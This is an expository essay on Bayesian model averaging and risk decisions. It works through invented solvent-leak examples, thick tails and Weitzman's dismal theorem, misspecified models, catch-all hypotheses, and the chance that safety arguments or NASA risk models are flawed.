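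Later theoretical work supports the predictive results more broadly. In *Model Averaging Is Asymptotically Better Than Model Selection For Prediction*, Le and Clarke (2022) examined six ways of combining models, including Bayesian averaging and random forests, which combine many decision trees. For each, they identified conditions under which the combination predicts at least as well as any of its components as the amount of data grows without limit. This does not establish whether the same is true with data from only 23 shuttle flights.

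Held-out flights would not have settled the Challenger case either. Like more quiet runs of the reactor, they could not test the prediction under the conditions that mattered, which here meant colder temperatures. Averaging could have been perfectly calibrated on flights above 53°F and still have given the wrong interval at 31°F.

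## The probability of harm when explanations disagree

In the Challenger example, averaging barely changed the estimated probability of erosion. It changes an estimate far more when the likeliest explanation predicts almost no harm and a less likely one predicts a great deal. If explanation i has posterior weight wᵢ and gives harm a probability of pᵢ, the marginal probability of harm is

P(harm) = Σwᵢpᵢ

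Suppose that a plant could clean its storage tanks with a new solvent. According to explanation A, the solvent does nothing to the tank lining, and the chance that one cleaning causes a leak is one in a million. According to explanation B, the solvent attacks the glue that holds the lining in place, and the chance is 0.2. The evidence so far gives A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1. (These numbers are invented too.) The marginal probability of a leak is

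0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0000009 + 0.02 ≈ 0.02

The combined probability of harm, 0.02, is about 20,000 times A's estimate, although A is nine times as likely as B. Nearly all of the risk comes from B. Lowering A's estimate from one in a million to one in a billion would therefore leave the total at 0.02, but halving B's weight would halve the total. The same applies when A is a safety analysis and B is the possibility that the analysis contains a serious mistake.

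Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare averaging to a vote in a committee where one unknown member has the correct theory. If that member is in the minority, the vote can understate the danger. In the solvent example, if B is true, the true risk is 0.2, ten times the average. But the true risk cannot exceed the average divided by the true explanation's weight, because the average includes that explanation's term, wᵢpᵢ.

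### The break-even probability

Whether a 2% risk is too high depends on the stakes. Suppose that using the solvent saves $1,000 per tank if nothing goes wrong, and that a leak costs $1 million. In units of $1,000, the gain G is 1 and the loss L is 1,000. If the probability of a leak is p, the expected result of one cleaning is (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive only if

p < G ÷ (G + L) = 1 ÷ 1,001 ≈ 0.001

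| Forecast | Probability of a leak | Expected result of one cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.000001 | gain of $999 |
| B alone | 0.2 | loss of $199,200 |
| Average | 0.02 | loss of $19,021 |

A manager who relies on A will clean the tank. One who uses the average also thinks A is probably true but will not clean it, because the averaged risk is about 20 times the break-even probability. At these stakes, cleaning the tank would be worthwhile only if B's weight were below about 0.5%.

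If a leak cost only $10,000, the break-even probability would be 1/11, or about 9%, and both managers would go ahead. Averaging therefore changes the decision only when the break-even probability lies between the two forecasts. The formula treats a loss of $1 million as a thousand times as bad as a loss of $1,000. If losing $1 million would bankrupt a firm, it should set a lower threshold.

Averaging can also make a forecaster less cautious. With the weights swapped, so that B has 0.9 and A has 0.1, the marginal probability is about 0.18, lower than the 0.2 that B gives. If a leak cost $4,300, the break-even probability would be about 0.189. A manager relying on B would expect to lose $60 on the tank and would refuse, but one using the average would expect to gain $46 and would go ahead. The average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts. It is higher than the likeliest explanation's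 forecast when the weighted average of the other forecasts is higher, and lower when that average is lower.

### Cleaning 25 tanks

As in the reactor case, a risk that comes from doubt between explanations behaves differently over many uses from one that comes from chance. Suppose that the plant has 25 identical tanks and cleans each one once. Either A is true of all of them or B is. The probability of at least one leak is therefore

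0.9 × (1 − 0.999999²⁵) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.8²⁵) ≈ 0.00002 + 0.09962 ≈ 0.10

The correct method is to calculate the result for all 25 tanks under each explanation, and then average those results. Taking the averaged 2% and treating the tanks as independent gives 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 0.40, which is wrong because it averages over the explanations too early.

| Outcome for 25 tanks | Doubt between A and B | Independent 2% risk for each tank |
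|---|---|---|
| Expected number of leaks | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least one leak | 10% | 40% |
| Five or more leaks | 6% | 0.01% |

The expected number of leaks is the same, so if every leak costs $1 million and the plant cleans all the tanks regardless, the expected cost is the same too. But because the leaks are correlated, treating the tanks as independent overstates the chance of at least one leak fourfold and understates the chance of five or more by a factor of several hundred. The understatement would matter more to an insurer, or to a plant equipped to handle only two leaks.

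Limiting the risk of each action also does not limit the total risk. Bengio and colleagues simulated a rule that blocks any action whose probability of harm exceeds a chosen threshold, in episodes of up to 25 actions. They note that if every action carried a 10% risk, the chance of harm during an episode would be about 93%. This calculation assumes that the risks are independent, as they would be if the true theory were known. If the 10% instead came from averaging two equally likely theories, one putting the risk of each action at zero and the other at 20%, the chance of harm during an episode would be about 50%. Where a single accident would end the operation, the threshold has to account for the number of actions.

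### Learning which explanation is true

Each cleaning also provides evidence. If the plant cleans ten tanks and none leaks, the result had a probability of almost 1 under A and 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, under B. B's new weight is

(0.1 × 0.107) ÷ (0.1 × 0.107 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.012

The averaged risk for the next tank falls to about 0.0024, roughly an eighth of what it was but still more than twice the break-even probability. It would take 14 tanks without a leak to bring the risk below 0.001, and the chance that at least one of those 14 leaks is almost 10%.

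Sometimes that risk is worth taking. Suppose the plant cleans its tanks one at a time and stops using the solvent after the first leak. Under B, it would clean four tanks safely on average before losing $1 million, for an average net loss of $996,000. Under A, it would save about $999 per tank. If B has a weight of 0.1 and A has a weight of 0.9, the plan has a positive expected result when there are at least 111 tanks to clean, even though cleaning just one tank has an expected loss. This reasoning holds only if the plant can survive the loss and would notice a leak at once.

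A safer way to learn is to find something cheap on which A and B disagree. Suppose that an engineer soaks a scrap of lining in the solvent overnight. Under A, the scrap has a 1% chance of coming loose, and under B it has a 90% chance. If it holds, B's weight falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.011

That is slightly lower than after ten leak-free tanks, and nobody has put a tank at risk. If the scrap comes loose, B's weight rises to 0.91 and the averaged risk rises to 18%.

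Bengio and colleagues explain that each independent observation raises the logarithm of the true theory's odds against a rival by an average amount equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions. The same divergence measures how much averaging improves the expected logarithmic score. If A is true, a leak-free cleaning raises the logarithm of its odds by about 0.22, and a soak test raises it by about 2.2 on average. Theories that predict the same observations keep the odds their priors gave them, as the two reactor explanations did during the quiet runs. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a theory about when harm occurs and another about when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, no number of them can distinguish the two theories.

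A test is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. For a manager with one tank to clean, a single soak test is worth nothing, because the averaged risk after a good result is about 0.0022, still above the break-even probability. Two good results would lower the risk to about 0.0002, and the manager would then clean the tank. The pair of tests is worth up to $682, allowing for the chance that one of the scraps comes loose. Learning for certain which explanation was true would be worth $899. The calculation assumes that errors in the two tests are independent. If both scraps came from an unusually well-glued piece of lining, the second test would add little.

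### An unknown spread makes the tails thicker

The two explanations for the solvent each gave a probability of harm directly. In many risk problems, harm occurs when a quantity such as pressure or temperature passes a limit, and the explanations differ on how widely that quantity varies.

Suppose harm occurs if a reading is more than 4 units above its usual value. One explanation, with a weight of 0.9, is that readings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Another, with a weight of 0.1, is that the standard deviation is 2. The probability of harm is about 0.003% under the first explanation and 2.3% under the second. The weighted average is about 0.23%, more than 70 times the probability under the more likely explanation. Averaging has little effect on the probability of a reading within 1 unit of the usual value, which falls only from 68% to 65%.

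Usually the spread, s, could take any positive value, and the analyst has to estimate it from data. Each value of s is then a separate explanation, and the averaged prediction is

f(y) = ∫ h(y | s) p(s | data) ds

where h is the distribution of the reading y for a given spread. The data favour values of s near the observed spread, but larger values keep some weight and supply most of the probability far from the centre. If h is normal with a known mean, the prior is proportional to 1/s and there are n observations, the integral has an exact solution. It is Student's t distribution with n degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve with thicker tails.

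A standard unit in the following table is the standard deviation estimated from the data, and the probabilities cover both directions.

| How well the spread is known | Chance of being more than four standard units from the mean |
|---|---|
| Known exactly (normal distribution) | 0.006%, or 1 in 16,000 |
| Estimated from 30 observations | 0.038%, or 1 in 2,600 |
| Estimated from 10 observations | 0.25%, or 1 in 400 |
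| Estimated from 5 observations | 1.0%, or 1 in 97 |
| Estimated from 3 observations | 2.8%, or 1 in 36 |

An analyst who estimates the spread from ten observations and treats that estimate as exact understates this risk by a factor of about 40. The factor grows with distance. At ten standard units, the t distribution for ten observations gives a probability of about 1 in 630,000, and the normal distribution gives less than 1 in 10²².

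More observations bring the two distributions closer together, but for any finite number of observations, the ratio between their tails still grows without limit at more extreme values. The effect does not depend on the bell curve. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) cites a proof by Michael Schwarz that an unknown spread produces tails of this kind even if the readings would have firm limits once the spread was known. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) uses the method to forecast events more extreme than any on record, averaging over the unknown parameters of a tail distribution.

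### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued that thick tails could matter more to climate policy than the discount rate, which economists had been arguing about for years. He asked how much consumption people today would give up to guarantee one extra unit about two centuries from now. With a standard utility function, the answer is

price = β × E[C^(−η)]

where C is future consumption relative to today's, after subtracting climate damage, β is a discount for time, and E is the expected value. The number η (eta) sets how quickly an extra unit becomes more valuable as people get poorer. Weitzman considered 2 a plausible value, in which case people left with a tenth of today's consumption would value an extra unit 100 times as much.

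If the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution with a known spread, the expected value of an extra unit is finite. If the spread has to be estimated, the distribution becomes a Student t. The probability of a fall of size x in the logarithm then shrinks only as a power of x, while the value of an extra unit grows as e^(ηx). An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the expected value is infinite, however much data there is. John Geweke pointed out this example in 2001, and Weitzman later extended it to a broad class of distributions and called the result the dismal theorem.

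Weitzman thought the price should be finite, so he put a floor under consumption, linked to how much a society would pay to reduce a small risk of its own destruction. If that value is 100 times consumption per person, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and an extra unit of consumption there is worth about 10,000 times as much as one today. If the value is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1% and the extra unit is worth about a million times as much. Under the theorem, the price rises without limit as this value does. Any floor makes the price finite, but the price may then depend heavily on where the floor is, which nobody knows.

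Weitzman made a rough estimate of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, to show that this might matter in practice. He treated 22 studies cited in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as equally credible. Their average estimate was a 5% chance of more than 7°C of warming. He judged the chance of more than 10°C to be about 1%.

Weitzman then allowed for carbon that warming might release, for instance from thawing permafrost. In the usual formula, warming equals 1.2°C ÷ (1 − g), where g measures feedback. A sensitivity of 7°C corresponds to a g of about 0.83, to which he added 0.067 based on a study of ice cores. This raises the warming from 7°C to 11.5°C. The same addition raises 10°C to 22.6°C, but 3°C to only 3.6°C. He rounded the results to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called them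 "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

### Nordhaus's reply

The models of climate and the economy that Weitzman criticised included William Nordhaus's. Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, and he developed the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

Nordhaus's most effective objection concerns Weitzman's utility function. Suppose an asteroid might wipe out all consumption, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's original function, society should pay even if the probability of impact were 10^(−1,000,000). Nordhaus thought it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, which makes the expected loss finite no matter how thick the tail of the distribution is.

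Nordhaus also disputed the tail itself. Ice cores from Vostok in Antarctica show how temperature and carbon dioxide moved together over 400,000 years. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, this relationship exaggerates the gas's effect on temperature and gives an upper limit. Nordhaus put the limit at about 11°C per doubling of carbon dioxide and suggested cutting off the distribution at around 12°C. But Weitzman had already argued that a limit on temperature would not limit the harm, since nobody knows how bad such warming would be. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he added that almost any formula can fit the damage economists assume for small temperature rises, but that these formulas can differ enormously for large ones, just as the line and the curves pass through the same three readings and then separate.

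As evidence on the harm, Nordhaus collected ten-year falls in output per person from 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, the worst of which was an 89% fall in Liberia. Large falls were common, but their frequency dropped too quickly with size to produce an infinite result unless η was at least about 4, which he considered higher than people's normal aversion to risk. The large falls came mainly from wars and swings in the oil market, while much of the world carried on as usual. They are therefore weak evidence about a world 10°C warmer, just as launches above 53°F were weak evidence about a launch at 31°F.

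Nordhaus and Weitzman also disagreed about how to combine the 22 studies. Nordhaus imagined dividing 10,010 observations of one quantity into a group of 10 and a group of 10,000. Averaging the 95th percentiles of the two groups' estimates gives a figure more than 15 times the one from pooling all the data. He therefore thought Weitzman had exaggerated the upper tail. Weitzman answered that most climate scientists would regard the studies as different models, not as repeated samples from the same one, and he loosely defended his method as Bayesian model averaging.

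Combining the studies should narrow the estimate if they are separate pieces of evidence about one explanation, but if they are rival explanations, averaging should keep the disagreement between them. The 22 studies were probably a mixture, since they used different methods but drew on some of the same records. Even for rival explanations, the analyst should average the full distributions and then read off the percentile, rather than average the percentiles. Weitzman conceded that the chance of more than 10°C of warming might be 2% instead of his estimate of 5%, but he still found that disturbing.

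Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem includes no policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their damage should not affect how much anyone spends on stopping asteroids. In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) answered this by extending the theorem to policies that make extreme warming less likely without ruling it out. He combined the damage formula from Nordhaus's own model, in which damage grows with the square of the warming, with a published distribution of climate sensitivity whose density falls as one over the square of the sensitivity. If cutting emissions does not thin the distribution's tail, expected welfare is finite only when η is below 1.5.

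Millner concluded that only the objections to the utility function succeed. He found that a slightly more general function keeps the result finite and, for plausible settings, fairly insensitive to the tail. The infinite price therefore comes from how Weitzman valued extreme losses as well as from averaging over an unknown spread. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues reached a similar result by identifying which utility functions prevent a cost-benefit analysis from depending on the assumed shape of the tail.

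The narrower claim that unlikely outcomes can dominate the expected cost is better supported. *Testing the dismal theorem* examined the tails of estimates of damage from carbon emissions in three widely used models. Results from two models did not support the theorem, but results from the third did at low discount rates. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) agreed that tail events need careful analysis, but found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. Quiggin (2017) left out thick tails, unlimited losses and any event with a probability of 1% or less, yet most of the cost of carbon dioxide emissions still came from the upper part of the range of climate sensitivity. Similarly, nearly all the expected cost of using the solvent comes from an explanation with a weight of 0.1.

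## When the averaged prediction is itself wrong or overconfident

The solvent calculation assumed that either A or B was true. If both were false and the solvent instead corroded the valves, the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would still add up to one, but the averaged risk of 2% would not include the risk from corrosion. Statisticians call it misspecification when no explanation on the list is true. This is common because most models are simplifications. Many of the guarantees for averaging, including those proposed for AI systems, require the true explanation to be on the list, so misspecification undermines them.

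### More data, worse predictions

Müller and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fair coin and a forecaster who considers only two explanations, that the coin lands heads 30% of the time or that it lands heads 60% of the time. With equal priors, the forecaster initially gives heads a 45% chance.

Each head doubles the odds in favour of the 60% explanation, because 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2. Each tail multiplies them by 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or 4/7. A head and a tail together multiply the odds by 8/7, so after n tosses, half of them heads, the odds are (8/7)^(n/2).

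| Tosses, half of them heads | Odds for the 60% explanation | Its weight | Forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 45% |
| 10 | 1.9 to 1 | 66% | 49.8% |
| 50 | 28 to 1 | 97% | 59.0% |
| 100 | 794 to 1 | 99.9% | 59.96% |

After ten tosses the forecast is almost exactly right, because the errors of the two explanations happen to cancel. It gets worse with more tosses, and by the hundredth the forecaster is nearly certain of a false explanation, so the average is no better than that explanation alone.

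The weight has gone to the explanation closer to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews proofs that this usually happens when no explanation is true. Jewson adds that a poor prior matters less as data accumulate, but that more data generally cannot reduce the effect of a wrong model.

With a limited number of tosses, the closer explanation may not get the most weight. In about 7% of sequences of 100 tosses, the coin lands heads 42 times or fewer, and the forecaster then gives the 30% explanation a weight above 95%.

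White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, generated noisy readings from a sine wave and fitted a straight line to 15, 50 and then 250 of them. The band of plausible lines narrowed as the number of readings grew, even though no straight line can match a sine wave.

Sometimes the weight does not even settle on the closest explanation. In Grünwald and van Ommen's *Inconsistency of Bayesian inference for misspecified linear models* (2017), the models assumed that every observation was equally noisy, although some were noisier than others. As the amount of data grew, the weight moved to worse and worse models with more and more variables.

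### Equally wrong explanations

Now suppose the two candidate explanations put the probability of heads at 40% and 60%, so that they are equally wrong about the fair coin. Equal weights would give exactly the right forecast, but the odds in favour of the 60% explanation are 1.5 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. The gap between heads and tails tends to grow with the number of tosses. After 100 tosses, one of the two explanations has a weight above 99% in about 27% of sequences. After 10,000 tosses, this happens in about 91% of sequences, and either explanation is equally likely to be the favoured one.

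Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, prove a general version of this. When two models are about equally wrong and the dataset is large, one ends up with a weight near 1 and the other with a weight near 0. Which one gets the higher weight is random, with about equal odds for each.

Ziheng Yang and Tianqi Zhu had reached a similar result in 2018 while trying to explain a problem biologists had noticed with evolutionary trees, which show how species are related. Bayesian analyses of genetic data often give a tree a probability near 100% even when it is clearly wrong. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' account of the work, *Bayesian model selection shows extremely polarized behavior when the models are wrong* (2018), compares the method to a sage who is asked whether a grey world is black or white, and answers "black" one time and "white" the next,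 each time with total confidence. Yang and Zhu offered this as a possible but unproven explanation for the trees' high probabilities.

In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) looked for the same behaviour in published work. A well-known study of the economy had compared nine versions of a model, and one of them received a weight of 99%. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times to imitate other datasets that chance might have produced. One version received a weight above 99% in 35% of the resamples, but that version varied among five of the nine. The economists themselves had carried on with a different version from the one weighted at 99%, so they were apparently not persuaded by that result. In a study of how the brain processes speech, the original data implied with certainty that sound entered the network through one region,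 but some of the resamples implied with equal certainty that it entered through another.

Oelrich and colleagues analyzed regression models mathematically and found three conditions that make such overconfidence likely: the models approximate the truth in very different ways, they are flexible in ways they do not share, or they underestimate the noise. The first condition is a problem for anyone following Draper's advice to include alternatives with substantially different predictions. A few widely separated explanations represent the range of possibilities, but their weights can change drastically from one dataset to the next. Oelrich and colleagues would prefer to include more explanations between them, but accept that this is rarely feasible.

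### Changing how the weights are set

The simplest fix is to give the data less weight. Jewson describes methods that raise the likelihood to a power below one before applying Bayes' rule. With a power of 0.1, 100 tosses of the coin count as ten, so the odds are 1.9 to 1 and the forecast is close to 50%. But after 1,000 tosses the odds are 794 to 1 again, so this method only delays the problem unless the power keeps shrinking as the tosses accumulate.

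Huggins and Miller use bagging, which averages the weights over many resampled versions of the data. If 100 coin tosses produce 56 heads, ordinary averaging gives a weight of 99.2% to the explanation that the chance of heads is 60%, against the alternative that it is 40%. Bagging reduces this weight to about 87%, because many resamples contain fewer heads. With smaller resamples and enough data, the weights of two equally wrong models approach one half each. In regressions and evolutionary trees, Huggins and Miller found that bagging gave more stable results when all the models were wrong. When one model was right, bagging gave it slightly less weight. Bagging does not choose the weights to give good predictions.

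In stacking, the analyst leaves out one observation at a time, fits each model to the rest, and records the probability each model gives to the missing observation. The analyst then chooses the weights that give the combined forecast the best total logarithmic score on those observations. For a fair coin and two models that put the chance of heads at 30% and 60%, the weights approach 1/3 and 2/3, because 1/3 × 0.3 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.5. More tosses therefore bring the combined forecast closer to the truth.

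McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, apply a similar idea to whole distributions over a model's unknown quantities. Let Q be a set of weights over explanations θ, and let Π be the prior. Ordinary Bayesian weights are the Q that minimises

−(1/n) Σᵢ Σ_θ Q(θ) ln p(xᵢ | θ) + KL(Q, Π) ÷ n

where the xᵢ are the n observations and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the prior. The predictively oriented weights minimise

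−(1/n) Σᵢ ln [Σ_θ Q(θ) p(xᵢ | θ)] + KL(Q, Π) ÷ n

The two versions differ only in where the logarithm is taken. The ordinary version averages the explanations' separate scores, so with enough data the best choice is to put all the weight on the explanation with the best score. The new version scores the averaged forecast. For the coin, the 60% explanation has an average loss of 0.714 per toss and the 30% explanation has 0.780, so under the ordinary version any mixture scores worse than the 60% explanation alone. Under the new version, giving 2/3 of the weight to the 60% explanation and 1/3 to the 30% explanation produces a forecast of 50%, which has a loss of 0.693, the lowest possible for a fair coin.

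McLatchie and colleagues prove that their weights converge on a single explanation if it is true, and otherwise on the mixture that predicts best. They also fitted bell curves of fixed width to data of various shapes. When no such curve fitted the data, the predictively oriented forecasts stayed reasonable, while standard forecasts collapsed towards a single curve. White and colleagues tried the predictively oriented approach on a simulation of a pollutant spreading through porous ground. The approach described the uncertainty better than the standard method and could give less biased estimates of the physical quantities, though they call the work preliminary.

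These weights no longer measure how likely each explanation is to be true. A weight of 2/3 on the 60% explanation means only that giving it that share of the average is useful. The new weights also have no simple updating rule, so the forecaster cannot update them using only yesterday's weights and today's observation.

Neither stacking nor the predictively oriented method would help much with the forecast for the hotter run at the chemical plant. Both score a mixture by how well it predicts the kind of data already collected. The stable and threshold explanations predict the quiet runs equally well, so every mixture of them gets the same score. Stacking therefore can't single out one set of weights, and the predictively oriented method returns the prior.

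### Explanations missing from the list

Including the fair-coin explanation on the list would have solved the forecaster's problem. *Dissolving the star tree paradox* proposes a similar solution to one version of the puzzle about evolutionary trees. Biologists often compare only trees in which each branch splits in two. If the species separated all at once, in a pattern called a star tree, one of the two-way trees may still receive a very high probability. The paper suggests giving the star tree its own prior.

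A missing explanation can be added to the average only once somebody has thought of it. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that choosing the best available explanation may mean choosing the best of a "bad lot". Comparing the explanations on a list cannot show whether the true one is among them. Averaging has the same weakness, because Bayes' rule only divides the probability among the explanations it is given.

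Kyle Stanford uses examples from the history of science to argue that scientists often overlook rival theories. Darwin, for instance, thought that children resemble their parents because particles from all over the parent's body collect in the reproductive organs. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might instead resemble each other because the same inherited material had shaped both. Cases like this show that a list of explanations can be incomplete, but they don't give the probability that a particular list is incomplete.

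A catch-all hypothesis, that the truth is something not on the list, is an obvious addition but hard to use. Its prior is hard to choose, and its likelihood is even harder to determine. The likelihood is an average of the probabilities that every unlisted explanation gives to the data, weighted by how plausible each one is, and nobody can calculate that average without listing those explanations.

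The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon suggested comparing the listed explanations only with one another, because the catch-all doesn't affect that comparison. After the chemist's test, the stable explanation is three times as likely as the threshold explanation, whether the catch-all has a weight of 1% or 90%. That may be enough for a scientist choosing which theory to pursue, but the plant manager needs the probability of an accident, which also depends on the catch-all.

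In narrow problems, a forecaster can write down a usable catch-all explanation. Suppose the forecaster gives a prior of 10% to "some other bias", with every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible, and splits the remaining 90% equally between the 30% and 60% explanations. If half the tosses are heads, the catch-all's weight is 18% after 100 tosses, 54% after 200 and 98% after 400, by which point the forecast has returned to about 50%. The catch-all works here because the forecaster knows every bias a coin could have. It would not help with a coin that tends to repeat its last result, because no fixed bias describes that behavior.

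At the chemical plant, nobody can write such a list, but it is still possible to work out how much the omission could matter. After the chemist's test, the averaged risk was about 12.6%. If a catch-all takes 10% of the weight from the two explanations in proportion, and q is the unknown chance of an accident under it, the risk is

0.9 × 12.6% + 0.1 × q

This probability is between about 11% and 21%, so a manager who would refuse a 10% risk can refuse without knowing q. Now suppose that tests of the solvent have eliminated explanation B, leaving A with 99% and a catch-all for unlisted explanations with 1%. With a break-even probability of about 0.1%, cleaning the tank is worthwhile only if the probability of a leak under the unlisted explanations is below about 10%, which the manager has to judge directly.

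### The chance that a safety argument is flawed

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg applied this reasoning to scientific safety arguments in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When an expert calculates a very small risk, they pointed out, the figure is the risk if the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

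The argument gives only P(X | A), the probability of X if the argument is sound. It may be unsound because the underlying theory is wrong, the model misrepresents the situation, or the calculation contains a mistake. For example, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of about 6 megatons. It was about 15 megatons because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the bomb as inert.

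Their main case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Before it started in 2008, some people feared that it might create a small black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the collider's. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the planet, whereas one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. Physicists added an argument from white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes and have survived.

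Suppose that such an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, and that one argument in a thousand of this quality has a serious flaw. (These numbers are illustrative.) The total then depends on the risk if the argument is flawed:

| Risk of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |

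A more precise calculation would change none of these totals by more than a factor of two. Adding another argument that might fail for different reasons could change them much more. If each of two arguments has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. A second argument would reduce the chance of error less if it relied on the same theory of gravity as the first.

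The main objection is that nobody has calculated the left-hand column of the table, so a critic can get almost any total by choosing a suitable guess. A flawed argument may still have a true conclusion, and most exotic disasters people can imagine would not happen even if nobody had argued against them. The chance of a flaw is also uncertain. Retracted papers give some indication of how often published science goes wrong, but many errors never lead to a retraction, and an argument about the end of the world receives more scrutiny than most.

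The objection shows that the formula does not measure the risk. It does not justify reporting one in a billion as the total risk, because doing so amounts to guessing that the second term is negligible. The formula is most useful for working out what someone would have to believe to conclude that the activity is safe enough.

### Accidents that the risk models left out

For machines with a long record, engineers can replace part of the guess with data. In probabilistic risk assessment, the standard method, they list accident scenarios, estimate the probability of each and add up the probabilities, so the total omits any scenario missing from the list. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a NASA-funded study, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) estimated how much risk these totals had left out.

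A space shuttle risk model built after the loss of Columbia in 2003, when applied to earlier flights, gives a risk of about 1 in 12 of losing the crew on the first flight. Removing what engineers learned from the Challenger and Columbia accidents gives an estimate of what a detailed assessment at the time would have found. Just before the 25th flight, on which Challenger was lost, the risk calculated with those lessons included was about five times that estimate. Both figures are calculated, and the later model may have omissions of its own.

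Uncrewed rockets have failed often enough to provide direct evidence. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, developed in a hurry during the Cold War, the initial chance of failure was about ten times the chance from known risks alone. The ratio was about three for the American Atlas and about one for Delta, because Delta was based on an earlier rocket whose failures had already revealed most of the unknown risks. The total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed each cause of failure after it appeared.

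The ratio of observed to predicted accident rates is similar for nuclear power, though it is based on far fewer accidents. An influential American study in 1975 estimated the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Benjamin and colleagues counted three such accidents worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 5,000, which is four times the prediction. Three accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely, so a 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.8 to 12. The causes are more informative than the ratio, since Benjamin and colleagues attribute Three Mile Island and Chernobyl to factors that existing risk analyses had not covered, and only Fukushima to a known risk.

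They suggest adding a margin to the calculated risk, expressed as a multiple of that risk. The margin is zero for a system that has had at least 125 flights or similar uses and whose failure rate has levelled off. It is about four for a new technology developed under significant time pressure by an organisation that values cost or schedule at least as highly as safety, and up to nine in extreme cases. With a margin of four, a calculated risk of 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 200.

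Multiplying the calculated risk by a fixed factor assumes that the unknown risk shrinks along with the known one. Benjamin and colleagues defend this by pointing out that many improvements protect against more than their original target. After Columbia, for instance, NASA began inspecting shuttles in orbit for foam damage, which also helped detect damage from tiny meteoroids. But they concede that a very narrow fix would not have this benefit. In that case Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula is the better guide, because its second term stays the same however small the calculated risk becomes. If an argument put the risk at one in a billion but had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, multiplying that risk by five would give a falsely reassuring estimate.

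### Duplicates and default priors

Even a list that includes the true explanation can give a misleading average if its priors are arbitrary. With equal priors and no evidence, explanations A and B for the solvent give a 10% chance of a leak. If an analyst divides A into nine versions, each with a different reason why the solvent is harmless, and gives all ten explanations equal priors, the chance falls to 2%. With 999 versions of A it falls to 0.02%, which is below the break-even probability, so the manager cleans the tank.

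The extra versions of A add no information about the solvent. Tests can still shift weight between A and B, but they cannot remove the distortion, because the versions of A make the same predictions and so gain or lose weight together. With 999 versions, the odds in favour of A will always be 999 times what they would have been with one. Draper's remedy of splitting one prior among near-duplicates works only if somebody recognises them. Stacking is less vulnerable because adding a duplicate does not widen the range of forecasts that the weighted average can produce.

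Priors on the unknown quantities within an explanation can distort the prediction just as much. Suppose that each run of the reactor at its usual temperature has the same unknown chance of trouble. After forty runs without trouble, a prior that treats every chance from 0 to 1 as equally plausible puts the risk on the next run at 1/42, or 2.4%. Jeffreys's prior, a popular default that gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, puts it at 0.5/41, or 1.2%. A more extreme prior of the same kind, with 0.01 in place of 0.5, gives about 0.025%. Statisticians have described all three priors as ways to let the data determine the estimate.

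A hundred times as many quiet runs would cut all three figures to about a hundredth of their size, but the highest would still be about a hundred times the lowest. For an event that has never happened, more data shrink the difference between the estimates but not their ratio. The ratio matters when an accident would be very severe, so the prior still matters then, although analysts often say it stops mattering as data accumulate.

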